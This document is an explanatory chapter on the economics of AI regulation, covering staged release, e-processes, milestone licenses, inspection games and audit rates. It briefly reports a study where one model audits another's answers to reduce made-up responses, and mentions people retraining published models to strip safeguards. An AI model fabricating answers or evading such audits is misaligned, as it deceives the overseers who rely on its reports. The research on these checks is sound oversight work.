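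Payments that follow the evidence may suit private contracts better than regulation. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) design payments for a customer whose AI provider might secretly send requests to a cheaper model. In data they use, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds on 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus costs 3.4 times as much to run. If the customer pays a fixed amount per success and leaves after the first success, the provider earns more by using Sonnet. Among the contracts that prevent this, the one with the smallest maximum payment pays in proportion to a likelihood ratio between the two models' results.

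This is a hidden-action problem, since the provider decides which model to use after agreeing to the contract. The design is a proposal that Velasevic and colleagues tested on existing data, so it doesn't show that companies pay this way now. A customer also controls its own payments, whereas a regulator would have to limit what thousands of other people pay. For most AI rules, menus of pass-or-fail tests with different fees and user limits are therefore more practical than licenses with a separate earnings cap for every result.

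## Testing in stages and releasing in stages

The licenses described so far depend on one test before release. But some harms appear only once people use a model, and evidence often arrives in batches. A regulator can instead let the developer serve a limited number of users, study the results and then decide whether to widen access. It has to choose the size of the trial and make sure a developer can't profit by stopping the trial when the results happen to look good.

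### A limited trial before wide release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyzes an AI model whose harm to society nobody knows in advance. In the first of two periods, one developer can release the model to all households or to a smaller group. Early use may reveal how harmful the model is, and in the second period the developer can release it widely or withdraw it.

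Let v be what a user gains from the model after subtracting any expected harm to that user, and h the expected harm that each user causes to every household. The developer charges v, so it captures the whole benefit. It bears almost none of the harm. Its own exposure, χ, is somewhere between zero and that of a single household. In a single period, release benefits society if

v ≥ (N + χ)h

The developer would release whenever v ≥ χh, and it also tends to have a lower estimate of h than the regulator.

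In an invented example with χ = 0, 100 million households would each pay $100 per period to use the model. The regulator thinks the model is equally likely to cause no harm to others or a total of $300 of harm per user, an average of $150. The developer puts the chance of the harmful case at one in six, which makes its average $50. By the regulator's estimate, each early user costs society $50 on balance, but learning the truth is valuable because there is a 50% chance that the model is harmless.

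A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm but also exposes more people to it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial with m users is informative with probability (m/k)^a, where k is the number of users that guarantees an answer and a is between 0 and 1. The best trial size, up to a maximum of k, is

m = k(aΛN/k)^(1/(1 − a))

Λ is the expected benefit per household of deciding with the information, divided by the expected net harm per trial user. With k = 10 million, a = 0.05 and equal weight on both periods, Λ is 1, and the best trial has about 4.8 million users and a 96% chance of revealing the harm.

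| Policy | Expected net benefit to society over both periods |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone, with no possibility of withdrawal | −$10 billion |
| Release to everyone, then withdraw if harmful | $0 |
| Never release | $0 |
| Trial with 4.8 million users, then release only if harmless | $4.6 billion |

### Why taxes and liability fall short

The standard economic remedy for harm to third parties is a tax equal to the harm. Charging the developer for all the harm that occurs leads it to make the right decisions if it agrees with the regulator about the risks, but the tax fails if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. In the example, the developer expects to pay $50 per user and earn $100, so it releases the model to everyone at once.

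Liability also fails when the developer can't pay for all the damage. Suppose the developer shares the regulator's estimate but can't lose more than its revenue of $100 per user. It then expects to pay $100 half the time, which again averages $50, so it releases the model immediately.

A tax set in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm, works better. At $150 per user, it stops the developer from releasing to everyone immediately. But an optimistic developer thinks good news is likely, so it overvalues the trial and enrolls about 8.3 million users instead of 4.8 million. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to the developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to reduce it. If the tax can't exceed revenue, the trial costs the developer nothing per user, and the developer enrolls at least 10 million.

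With these numbers, the oversized trial of 8.3 million costs society about $40 million, less than 1% of the $4.6 billion benefit, while liability after the fact costs society the entire benefit. The case against upfront taxes is therefore much weaker here than the case against relying on liability.

### The two-stage rule and what it assumes

Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users directly. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if, by its own estimates, v ≥ (N + χ)h and otherwise limits the developer to the best trial size. In the second stage, it applies the same test to its updated estimates and either approves wide release or orders withdrawal.

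The regulator can set a limit on trial size without knowing what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants a trial at least as large as the limit and runs one of exactly that size. A per-user tax can't bring them all to the same size, because developers with different beliefs respond to it differently. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax confiscating all revenue from a trial of any other size would work as well as the limit, so the advantage comes from fixing the quantity rather than from requiring approval.

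The result has changed with the assumptions behind it. In the September 2024 revision of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the developer also chose how innovative to make its AI model, and the two-stage rule fell short of the best outcome. If more innovative models cause more expected harm even after screening, developers build models that are too risky because they know the regulator will still approve any whose benefits exceed their harms. The regulator could threaten to refuse every model except the ideal one, but it would have no reason to carry out the threat once a useful model existed. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) dropped the choice of innovation and concluded that the rule does reach the best outcome, as does the 2026 version. The rule therefore governs the release of finished models but doesn't ensure that developers build the right ones.

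The 2024 revision also found that upfront taxes work even when developers can't pay for all the harm. In its main model, trials of all sizes are equally informative, so developers have no reason to enroll too many users. Oversized trials become a problem only when larger trials reveal more.

A limit can't make a developer run a larger trial if the developer is more pessimistic than the regulator. The calculation also treats the regulator's beliefs as the right measure of welfare, so an overly fearful regulator would block good models even while following the rule exactly.

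The rule also does nothing to deter a developer that knows its model is harmful, since Guerreiro and colleagues designed it for shared uncertainty. In the example, such a developer could earn $482 million from the trial before having to withdraw. To satisfy the deterrence condition, the entry cost has to cover the trial's profit as well as the chance of wrongful approval:

trial profit + αR ≤ C

The simplest solution is to make the developer run the trial without profit, or deposit the proceeds and forfeit them if the model fails.

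Limited trials already exist. Guerreiro and colleagues report that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "sandboxes", which let firms test products on a small number of customers, in 2015, and that more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted them. They also cite Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, announced in April 2026. Anthropic restricted the release voluntarily, so this example doesn't show how developers would respond to a mandatory limit.

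### Stopping at a lucky moment

If a developer can check its results repeatedly and stop when they look good, an ordinary test no longer limits false approvals to the stated rate. Suppose the entry cost is $1 million, the prize is $20 million and a model exactly at the limit of non-compliance has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test. The next table shows what happens if the developer can apply the same pass mark to its running total after each of several equal batches. The figures assume bell-curve results and no extra cost per batch.

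| Number of checks | Chance of passing at least once | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | −$0.5 million |
| 5 | 7% | $0.4 million |
| 10 | 10% | $0.9 million |
| 100 | 19% | $2.8 million |

This developer would avoid a test that gave it only one chance to pass, but would take the same test if it had five chances. With unlimited chances, the model would be certain to pass eventually.

The remedy is an e-process, which extends the e-values used for single-round licenses to evidence that arrives over time. It is a sequence of non-negative scores E₁, E₂, … that satisfies

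E_P[E_τ] ≤ 1 for every non-compliant type P and every stopping rule τ

A stopping rule can use the results so far but not future ones. For example, the rule can be to stop as soon as the score reaches 20, but not to stop at the highest score the test will ever reach.

This definition limits how much a non-compliant developer can gain by checking repeatedly. Suppose the developer stops when its score first reaches a, which happens with probability q. Its average score when it stops is then at least qa. The definition caps this average at 1, so q is at most 1/a. This is Ville's inequality. A regulator that approves a model whenever its score reaches 20 will therefore approve a non-compliant one at most 5% of the time, however often the developer checks.

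The betting license from the previous section, divided by C, is an e-process if each new test item is a fresh, independent draw. The protection makes the test somewhat stricter. With the stake used earlier, a chatbot scores above 20 after 100 questions only if it got at most three wrong, while a one-time test with the same 5% limit allows four. The guarantee also requires every result to count toward the score. A later section covers developers that conceal results.

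### Paying at the end or at milestones

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) uses e-processes to design licenses for testing in stages. The developer pays C once and can stop after any round. The regulator may also set a stopping rule in advance, such as a fixed budget or deadline.

With deferred rewards, the developer receives nothing until testing ends, and its license can gain or lose value in the meantime. Such a license deters every non-compliant developer if and only if the license's value divided by C is an e-process.

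With incremental rewards, the developer earns rewards during the test and keeps them even if later results are bad. This suits staged release, because a regulator can withdraw a model but can't easily take back what the developer has already earned. The total can never fall, so to deter a non-compliant developer, the regulator must keep that developer's expected total over the whole test at or below C. A license that grew with the score but never shrank would usually break this limit.

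The simplest solution is to pay fixed amounts at milestones. If the developer receives r₁ when its score first reaches a₁, r₂ when it first reaches a₂, and so on, the license deters non-compliant developers whenever

r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C

Suppose C is $10 million and the license pays $40 million at a score of 10 and another $300 million at a score of 50.

| Score reached | Payment | Highest chance for a non-compliant model | Highest average payment to its developer |
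|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $40 million | 10% | $4 million |
| 50 | $300 million | 2% | $6 million |
| **Total** | $340 million | | $10 million |

A non-compliant developer can expect to earn at most $10 million, which equals its entry cost. If a compliant model reaches the milestones with probabilities of 90% and 80%, its developer can expect to earn $276 million, a profit of $266 million. The payments could come from sales instead of the government. After the first milestone, the regulator could let the developer serve enough users to earn $40 million, then raise the limit after the second.

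Each dollar paid early uses up more of the limit needed for deterrence. A dollar paid at a score of 10 counts as much toward the limit as five dollars paid at 50. Without the first milestone, the license could pay $500 million at the second. A regulator should therefore keep early access small unless the developer needs the income to continue, or early users provide information that laboratory tests can't.

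The same principle allows payments that rise continuously with the highest score so far, y. If the developer's total is C × A(y), where A never decreases, the license deters non-compliant developers whenever

∫₁^∞ A(y)/y² dy ≤ 1

Statisticians call such a function an adjuster. One example is A(y) = √y − 1. If C is $10 million, a developer whose score peaks at 100 receives $90 million. Another is A(y) = ½√y. Under this one, the developer gets back half the entry cost after the first round whatever the results, but receives only $50 million in total if the score peaks at 100.

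### When the developer stops

With incremental rewards, a developer in this model never has a reason to stop early, because further testing is free and can't reduce what it has received. Its only decision is how to bet on the next round. If each round had a cost, the developer would stop after poor results, but bluffing would be even less attractive.

With deferred rewards, the developer has to weigh a larger payment later against a smaller one now. Chugg and colleagues assume that it values the logarithm of its reward and discounts it by a factor δ for each round of delay. If the logarithm of the license's value grows by g per round on average, a good rule for a patient developer is to collect when the license first reaches

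exp(g/ln(1/δ))

in units of the entry cost. Suppose δ is 0.99 per question. For the earlier medical chatbot that gets 97% of questions right, g is about 0.037, so its developer would wait until the license was worth about 38 times its entry cost, or until it reached the cap. If the chatbot gets 92% right, g is only 0.0024 and the developer would collect at about 1.3 times the entry cost. A regulator that lets developers stop when they like may therefore end up with very little evidence about the models that only just comply, unless it sets a minimum score for release.

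A more precise version of the rule, which requires the developer to know the full distribution of its results, came within 2% of the best possible strategy in most of Chugg and colleagues' simulations. But when successes were rare and a single one could multiply the score by 55, it lost at least 29% of the achievable value. The regulator is still protected in such cases, because the deterrence condition holds whatever strategy the developer uses.

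### Subsidizing trials

Staged testing can also help developers that are unsure whether their products are good enough to justify a trial. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a regulator that refunds a share of the developer's testing costs if the product is approved. Neither side knows how effective the product is, and both learn from each trial. The developer can quit after any trial, and the regulator approves the product once an e-process, a running measure of statistical evidence, reaches a fixed level.

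In the simulation, an antibiotic cures 65% of patients, and the regulator requires a cure rate of at least 50%. The developer can run up to four trials with at most 200 patients each. A trial costs $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient, and approval is worth $240 million to the developer and $2 billion to society. The regulator approves the drug at a score of 20, which requires at least 128 cures among the first 200 patients. The drug has about a 64% chance of reaching that score in a first trial of 200 patients.

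The best subsidy, 10.8% of the costs, raises the benefit to society by about 5.5% compared with no subsidy and makes the developer about 22% less likely to give up. Dividing the testing into stages has a much larger effect. The staged design with the best subsidy raises the benefit to society by 50–60% over an unsubsidized single trial of up to 800 patients, and by more than 35% over such a trial with the best subsidy. Four full trials would cost $248 million, more than approval is worth, but the developer rarely needs all four and can stop when the drug looks unpromising.

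The refund hardly weakens deterrence, because the developer gets it only after approval. A developer that knew its drug was ineffective would have at most a 5% chance of approval over all the trials. That chance would be worth about $12 million, while the first trial alone would cost at least $49 million. Even a full refund of four trials would raise the developer's expected winnings to only about $24 million.

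Artola Velasco and colleagues count every approval as a benefit to society, even when the product is ineffective, and rely on the 5% limit to keep such approvals rare. That is tolerable for an antibiotic that may just fail to work. For an AI model that could cause serious harm, the regulator should subtract the expected damage of false approvals from the benefit to society before choosing a subsidy. This would generally make the best subsidy smaller.

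### Rewarding approval or long-run value

A regulator that monitors a model after release could tie part of the developer's reward to how the model performs over time. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar choice of rewards inside companies, where engineers test new product features and the company launches those that do well in a noisy experiment. The engineers know more than the company about how good their features are. The company can pay them a bonus for each launch, a share of the feature's long-run value, or both.

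If the engineer could be charged for losses without limit, a share of the value would be enough to make the engineer run only worthwhile experiments. Suppose an experiment costs the engineer $10,000 in effort and the company $30,000. If the engineer receives a quarter of the feature's value, that matches the engineer's quarter of the total cost, so the engineer runs an experiment only when it is worthwhile overall.

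This arrangement stops working if the engineer's losses are limited. Suppose a feature has a 40% chance of launching and earning $120,000, a 30% chance of launching and losing $200,000, and a 30% chance of not launching. The experiment loses $52,000 on average after costs. But if the engineer can't be charged more than $5,000 for a bad launch, they expect to gain $500 and run the experiment.

Liu and colleagues find that launch bonuses can be the better tool, despite their poor reputation for rewarding features that succeed by luck. They judge each contract by the share of the best achievable profit that it guarantees, whatever the engineer privately knows. In their basic model, a feature has one of two possible values, one known to both sides and the other known only to the engineer. If the value known to both sides is zero, a pure launch bonus is the best contract by this measure, however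 small the engineer's liability. The company sets the bonus so that an engineer whose feature is only just worth testing breaks even. This is the same reasoning as αR ≤ C, with the bonus as the prize and the engineer's effort as the entry cost.

The result depends on what the company knows. If the known value is high and the engineer's liability is very limited, no combination of bonus and value share guarantees the company any share of the profit. With somewhat greater liability, the best contract combines the two. The study concerns employees whose pay the company controls, so it supports only the modest conclusion about regulation that a threat to charge developers for later harm can't replace a strict test if they can't pay.

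### When staged release suits AI

A limited trial is useful only if the harm shows up in it. A few thousand users may be enough to reveal common problems, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, but rare harms need much larger trials. If a harm occurs once in ten million conversations, a regulator needs about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Some harms also depend on how many people use a model. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that each user causes the same amount of harm in a trial as in a full release, which may be badly wrong for political manipulation or financial instability. Suppose that in the earlier example the harm per user is proportional to the number of users and reaches $300 at full scale. In a trial with 4.8% of households, the regulator would measure only about $14 of harm per user and would approve a model that it should have withdrawn.

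A company that gives early access only to trusted organizations learns how well the model works for them but little about what criminals would do with it. Opening the trial to anyone would reveal more misuse, but limiting the number of users offers little protection if a single user could cause a catastrophe. For such dangers, the regulator needs convincing laboratory tests before it allows any outside access.

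Release also has to be reversible. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can shut off access, although it can't undo harm already done. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and keep using the model. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight and the two-stage rule reduces to a single decision to allow or forbid release. In the example, the regulator would forbid irreversible release because the expected harm of $150 per user exceeds the benefit of $100.

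A developer that plans to publish weights can still start with a hosted trial, which keeps the first stage reversible. The regulator should require stronger evidence for publication than for wide hosted access. Suppose the model provides $100 of benefit per user per year. After the trial, the regulator still sees a 20% chance that each user causes $300 of harm per year, and expects to know for certain within a year. Wide hosted access is worthwhile because the expected harm is only $60. In later years, a hosted model that the developer withdraws if it proves harmful is worth $80 per user per year on average, while published weights, which cannot be withdrawn, are worth $40. Publication is therefore justified only if openness adds at least $40 per user per year in other benefits.

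Even a good hosted trial can miss harms that arise when people retrain a published model to remove its safeguards. Before approving publication, the regulator should have testers try this retraining and count the results toward the model's score.

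## Deciding how often to inspect and how much to fine

A test before release shows how a model behaves, but many requirements concern what the developer does afterwards, when outsiders can't watch. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) cite Everalbum and Clearview AI, which kept personal data after people had asked them to delete it. This is hidden action, which an approval test does little to prevent. Regulators can't check every developer all the time, so they have to rely on reports, random inspections and fines.

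Suppose the developer of an approved medical chatbot must pay doctors to review conversations in which the chatbot may have given dangerous advice. The reviews cost $50 million a year, and users can't tell whether they take place.

### The fine-and-detection condition

Let S be what the developer saves by not complying, i the probability of an inspection, d the probability that an inspection finds the violation, and F the fine. A developer that violates the rule gains S and expects to pay i × d × F. It complies if

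i × d × F ≥ S

If a developer saves $50 million by violating a requirement, the fine is $500 million and inspections always find the violation, the regulator has to inspect at least 10% of the time to deter it. If inspections find only 80% of violations, the minimum rises to 12.5%.

F should include everything a developer loses when it is caught. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies applicants who can fake their qualifications, and counts the approval a cheat forfeits as well as the penalty. If losing approval would cost the chatbot's developer another $500 million in future profit, an inspection rate of 5% is enough.

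In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) count damage to reputation as well as the fine. In their illustration, based on India's data protection law, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion rupees and the damage to reputation is 1 billion. A company complies if its chance of suffering these losses is at least 2.9%. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

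### How far fines can replace inspections

This condition depends only on the product of the detection probability and the fine, so a regulator could apparently inspect very rarely and fine very heavily. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who assumed that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. The next table applies the reasoning to 100 developers, each of which could save $50 million by violating the rules. Each inspection costs $2 million and always finds a violation if there is one.

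| Fine | Inspection rate needed | Yearly cost of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | $100 million |
| $500 million | 10% | $20 million |
| $5 billion | 1% | $2 million |

In practice, one limit on this substitution is what a company can pay, as with liability. If a company has $200 million in assets, the regulator has to inspect it 25% of the time, even if the fine is $5 billion. If it has only $40 million, no inspection rate is high enough, because the company can't lose as much as it saves. Threatening to withdraw approval helps by giving the company more to lose. A start-up with $40 million in assets and $300 million in expected future profit from its chatbot has $340 million to lose, so an inspection rate of about 15% deters it. But the regulator may hesitate to withdraw approval for a chatbot that hospitals depend on, and developers may guess this.

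A legal cap on fines has the same effect as limited assets. If the cap is $100 million, the regulator has to inspect half of all developers every year, however much harm a violation does.

Many violations also never lead to a fine. Lin and colleagues report that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, and that authorities later reduced many of those fines. Some investigations presumably found no violation, so the chance of a fine for a proven violation is higher. But if that chance were only 1.3%, a $500 million fine would cost a caught developer $6.5 million on average, and even inspecting every developer wouldn't deter a violation that gains the developer $50 million.

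Wrongful findings are the strongest reason to avoid extreme fines. If an inspection wrongly finds a violation at a compliant developer with probability w, that developer also expects to pay some fines, and complying becomes less attractive. The condition changes to

i × (d − w) × F ≥ S

With d at 80% and w at 2%, the necessary inspection rate rises slightly, from 12.5% to 12.8%. The larger problem is the harm to developers who are wrongly fined. With a 10% inspection rate and a $500 million fine, a compliant developer has a 1 in 500 chance each year of a wrongful fine, for an average annual loss of $1 million. With a 1% rate and a $5 billion fine, the chance falls to 1 in 5,000 and the average loss stays the same, but a developer that is wrongly fined probably goes bankrupt.

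Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when checks can produce wrongful findings, the best amount of checking is the least that deters cheating. More checking only hurts honest applicants, and enough of it stops them from applying. They also find that an organization that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will choose the harshest penalty allowed and the fewest checks. If that harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty for society doesn't depend on how much cheats can gain. A regulator facing a more tempting violation should therefore inspect more often instead of raising the fine.

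Developers also differ in how much they lose when caught. As a regulator raises a single inspection rate for all developers, it first deters those with the most to lose, and deterring the rest may cost more than it is worth. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that some remaining violations therefore do not show that a policy has failed.

### The inspection game

So far the regulator has inspected at a fixed rate. But inspections cost money, and a regulator that expects every developer to comply has little reason to inspect. Economists model this as a game in which the developer decides whether to comply and the regulator decides whether to inspect, neither knowing what the other has chosen. If the regulator gains $40 million from each violation it catches, the payoffs are as follows.

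| | Regulator inspects | Regulator doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer violates** | Developer: −$450 million; regulator: $38 million | Developer: $50 million; regulator: $0 |
| **Developer complies** | Developer: $0; regulator: −$2 million | Developer: $0; regulator: $0 |

In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the regulator chooses at random whether to inspect and the developer chooses at random whether to comply. Any pair of fixed choices gives one side a reason to switch. If the regulator never inspects, the developer violates, which makes inspection worthwhile. Once the regulator inspects, the developer complies, and further inspection wastes money.

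If the developer violates with probability x, an inspection gains the regulator $40 million × x on average and costs $2 million. The regulator is willing to inspect some of the time, rather than always or never, only if the gain equals the cost, so x = 2/40, or 5%. If the regulator inspects with probability i, a violation saves the developer $50 million and costs it $500 million × i on average. The developer is willing to violate some of the time only if these amounts are equal, so i = 50/500, or 10%.

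The fine affects only the inspection rate. If it doubles to $1 billion, the regulator inspects 5% of the time and developers still violate 5% of the time, because the regulator responds to the larger fine by inspecting less. The next table shows other changes, each starting from the original numbers.

| Change | Inspections | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% |
| The fine doubles to $1 billion | 5% | 5% |
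| The saving doubles to $100 million | 20% | 5% |
| The cost of an inspection halves to $1 million | 10% | 2.5% |
| Inspections find only 80% of violations | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Inspecting a compliant developer costs the regulator an extra $2 million in complaints | 10% | 9.5% |

The fifth row uses the kind of imperfect inspection described in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013). The last row follows a formula from Agarwal and colleagues, who include a cost for auditing someone who has done nothing wrong. Cheaper and more accurate inspections reduce violations in this game, but heavier fines don't.

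This result depends on what the regulator wants. If the regulator also kept the fines, catching a violation would be worth $540 million to it, and the violation rate would fall to about 0.4%. Doubling the fine would then roughly halve violations. But paying a regulator out of fines gives it a reason to report violations that didn't happen. The section on who runs the tests discusses such incentives.

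Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, question the result on other grounds. They simulate citizens and inspectors who imitate the more successful members of their own group instead of calculating their best strategy. In very large groups, violations and inspections rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. In smaller groups, chance eventually eliminates one of the two behaviors, and high fines make violation more likely to disappear. Fines barely larger than the gain from violating also suppress violations, while medium fines suppress them least.

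The simulation is weak support for heavy fines on AI developers. In it, a behavior that nobody practices can never return, because there is nobody left to copy. But a real developer can work out for itself that the regulator has stopped inspecting.

Agarwal and colleagues apply a similar game to the training of AI models, in which one model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. The two models generally do not settle into the equilibrium, so the researchers keep adjusting the rewards during training. In programming tasks, this reduced made-up answers by as much as 52% compared with their best alternative method. The designer of a training run can change both sides' rewards at every step, whereas a government sets fines by law and can change them only slowly.

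### Committing to an inspection rate

A regulator can ensure that a developer always complies by committing in advance to an inspection rate slightly above 10%. At 11%, the expected fine for violating is $55 million, more than the $50 million the developer would save.

Committing to an inspection rate also costs society much less. Suppose each violation does $40 million of harm unless the regulator catches it. In the equilibrium without commitment, uncaught violations cost an average of $1.8 million per developer, and inspections cost another $0.2 million. If the regulator commits to an 11% inspection rate, inspections cost $0.22 million per developer and there are no violations.

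The promise is hard to keep because once every developer complies, inspections find nothing, and the regulator could save $2 million by canceling each one. If developers expect it to cancel, they return to the behavior in the game. A legal minimum number of inspections, a separate budget for them and a public lottery to choose the targets would each make the promise easier to believe. The regulator should announce the inspection rate but not which developer it will inspect next.

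If developers can keep track of inspections, a fixed yearly quota lets them violate freely once it is used up. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods. Suppose the regulator can make one visit in 12 months, a month's violation saves $50 million, and being caught leaves the developer $450 million worse off than if it had complied. In a version where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best schedule gives each of the first 11 months a 4.8% chance of a visit and the last month a 48% chance. If the regulator commits to this schedule, the developer complies until the visit, but can then violate without risk for the rest of the year.

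A fresh lottery each month avoids this, because a developer inspected in January could be inspected again in February and so still has a reason to comply. If the chance of inspection is slightly above 10% each month, the regulator makes about 1.2 visits a year on average, but its budget has to cover years with more visits.

### Which reports to check

Regulators usually receive reports before they decide where to inspect, and some reports need no checking. In 1979, Robert Townsend analyzed how to decide which reports to check, a problem known as costly state verification. In his model, an investor must pay for an audit to learn how much a business has earned. The best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The business owes a fixed amount, and the investor audits it only if it says it can't pay. A business that pays in full has nothing to gain by lying about its earnings, since it would owe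 the same amount anyway.

The equivalent rule for AI is to check the reports that reduce a developer's duties. Suppose developers classify their own models as high, medium or low risk. Safeguards for high-risk models cost $50 million more than for low-risk models and $20 million more than for medium-risk ones. The fine for a false report is $500 million, a check costs $2 million, and 100 developers report.

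| Reported risk | Largest saving from a false report | Chance of a check needed | Developers | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $0 | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| Medium | $20 million | 4% | 30 | 1.2 |
| Low | $50 million | 10% | 50 | 5 |

These checks cost $12.4 million on average. Checking every medium-risk and low-risk report would cost $160 million and deter no additional lies, because a guaranteed $500 million fine is far more than necessary.

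Townsend concentrated on rules under which the investor either always or never audits a given report, though he recognized that random audits could do better. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that random audits are generally best when the people who report dislike risk. They also found that someone who is audited and proves to be honest should receive a reward. Only honest people can collect the reward, so it encourages honesty without a larger fine.

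*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends this to large groups of people who may all lie at once, such as applicants for welfare benefits or credit. Each type of applicant can claim to be any other type, and higher claims bring larger payments. The regulator announces an audit probability for each claim, and every audit reveals whether the claim is true. If several patterns of lying and honesty are possible, Das and colleagues assume the one worst for the regulator.

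In this model, applicants whose honest payment is above a certain threshold tell the truth, and the rest all make whichever false claim pays best after expected penalties. A fast method can find nearly optimal audit rates. If audits are expensive, the best policy may let some applicants lie. Raising the penalty never hurts the regulator in the model, because the regulator can reduce audits in proportion without changing anyone's behavior.

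In one paper's simplest example, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2 and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. If the regulator inspects with probability p, a low type expects 2 − 4p from lying and 1 from telling the truth, so it tells the truth if p is above 25%. At exactly 25% it is indifferent, and in the worst case every low type lies. The regulator's payoff is then 0.25, compared with almost 1.9 at a slightly higher inspection rate. A regulator should therefore always set its inspection rate above this threshold.

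An audit budget that is large enough when applicants are honest can be too small when many of them lie. Suppose there are 100 applicants, half of each type, and the regulator can afford 20 audits. If everyone is honest, there are 50 high claims and each has a 40% chance of an audit, which is more than enough to deter lying. If everyone makes a high claim, the chance falls to 20% and lying becomes worthwhile. Das and colleagues prove that in such a case no audit policy can rule out this outcome. To prevent it, the regulator needs a budget for more than 25 audits, even though it would use fewer if everyone told the truth. An AI regulator that hires only enough inspectors for when developers behave well runs the same risk.

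The 25% threshold in the example assumes that audits are always accurate. If an audit exposed only 80% of false claims, the threshold would rise to about 31%. Das and colleagues leave inaccurate audits to future work.

### Checking whether a model has forgotten

Some violations leave only statistical traces. If people ask a company to delete their data, it can easily remove the records from a database, but a model trained on those records may still reflect them. Removing their influence without retraining the whole model is called machine unlearning. It usually makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to do it badly.

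Lin and colleagues model a company that chooses how thoroughly to remove the data and a regulator that chooses how many tests to run. A number ε measures what is left: 0 means complete removal, and larger values mean weaker removal. The lost accuracy is proportional to η²/ε, where η is the share of the training data that people want deleted. Each test misses the remaining influence with a probability of about e^(−ε), and the company fails if any test detects it. With m independent tests, the chance of detection is

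1 − e^(−mε)

A company that fails a test pays a fine and has to remove the data to a required standard. The regulator values fine revenue, low costs and thorough removal. Lin and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the regulator always runs some tests and the company never completely ignores deletion requests.

Their most surprising result is that a regulator may test less as deletion requests increase. More requests make thorough removal more costly, so the company removes data less thoroughly, which makes the violation easier to detect. The next table, calculated from their formulas, uses a fine 20 times the cost of one test.

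| Remaining influence (ε) | Chance that one test detects it | Regulator's best number of tests, on average | Overall chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 63% | 3.0 | 95% |

In the simulation with this fine, testing starts to decline once deletion requests cover more than 4.5% of the training data. With low fines, testing keeps increasing with the number of requests. The decline saves the regulator money but hurts the people who asked for deletion, because more of their data's influence remains.

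Lin and colleagues also compare keeping the number of tests secret with announcing it in advance. The regulator's overall payoff is always higher when it announces the number, which agrees with the result on commitment above. But a regulator that cares mainly about its finances announces fewer tests than it would run in secret, and the company then removes less data. Commitment therefore improves compliance only if the regulator values compliance enough.

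The model optimistically assumes that tests make independent mistakes and that the regulator has the most powerful test possible. It also gives false alarms a small, fixed probability, which the main analysis ignores. The zero-tolerance rule is very strict. In the simulations, a company that exactly met the required standard, an ε of 0.1, would still fail at least one of five tests 39% of the time. The experiments use a 7,850-parameter classifier of handwritten digits, so the results provide little evidence about large language models.

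### Repeated partial audits

An inspector may also have time to check only some of a developer's safeguards. Darapaneni and colleagues consider an auditor that checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and finds a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular faulty control is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%. Over c audits it becomes

1 − (1 − 0.32)^c

which is 69% after three. This assumes that the auditor picks the controls at random each time, that the fault remains, and that missing it once doesn't make the auditor more likely to miss it again. Other ways of choosing the controls give different results.

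| Controls checked | Chance of detection in one audit | In three audits |
|---|---|---|
| A new random selection each time | 32% | 69% |
| The same 8, selected at random once | 32% | 40% |
| A rotation that covers all 20 | 32% | 83% |

Inspecting controls in rotation works best against faults the company doesn't know about. It is risky against deliberate violations, because a company that knows which controls come next can repair those and neglect the others. Random selection is safer, provided the company doesn't learn in advance which controls were selected.

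Darapaneni and colleagues recommend making each check more accurate instead of adding auditors. But in their own example, perfect accuracy would raise the chance of detection in one audit from 32% to only 40%, while checking 16 controls would raise it to 64%. Automated checks could still be worthwhile if they let the auditor cover more controls at little cost.

Repeated audits reduce the fine needed to deter a developer that saves money once, but not one that saves money every year. If a developer saves $50 million once by skipping a repair, and the fault remains for three audits, a fine of $73 million is enough, compared with $156 million if there is only one audit. If it saves $50 million every year until it is caught, as with the chatbot reviews, the fine still has to be $156 million, because each additional year brings another $50 million along with another 32% risk of being caught.

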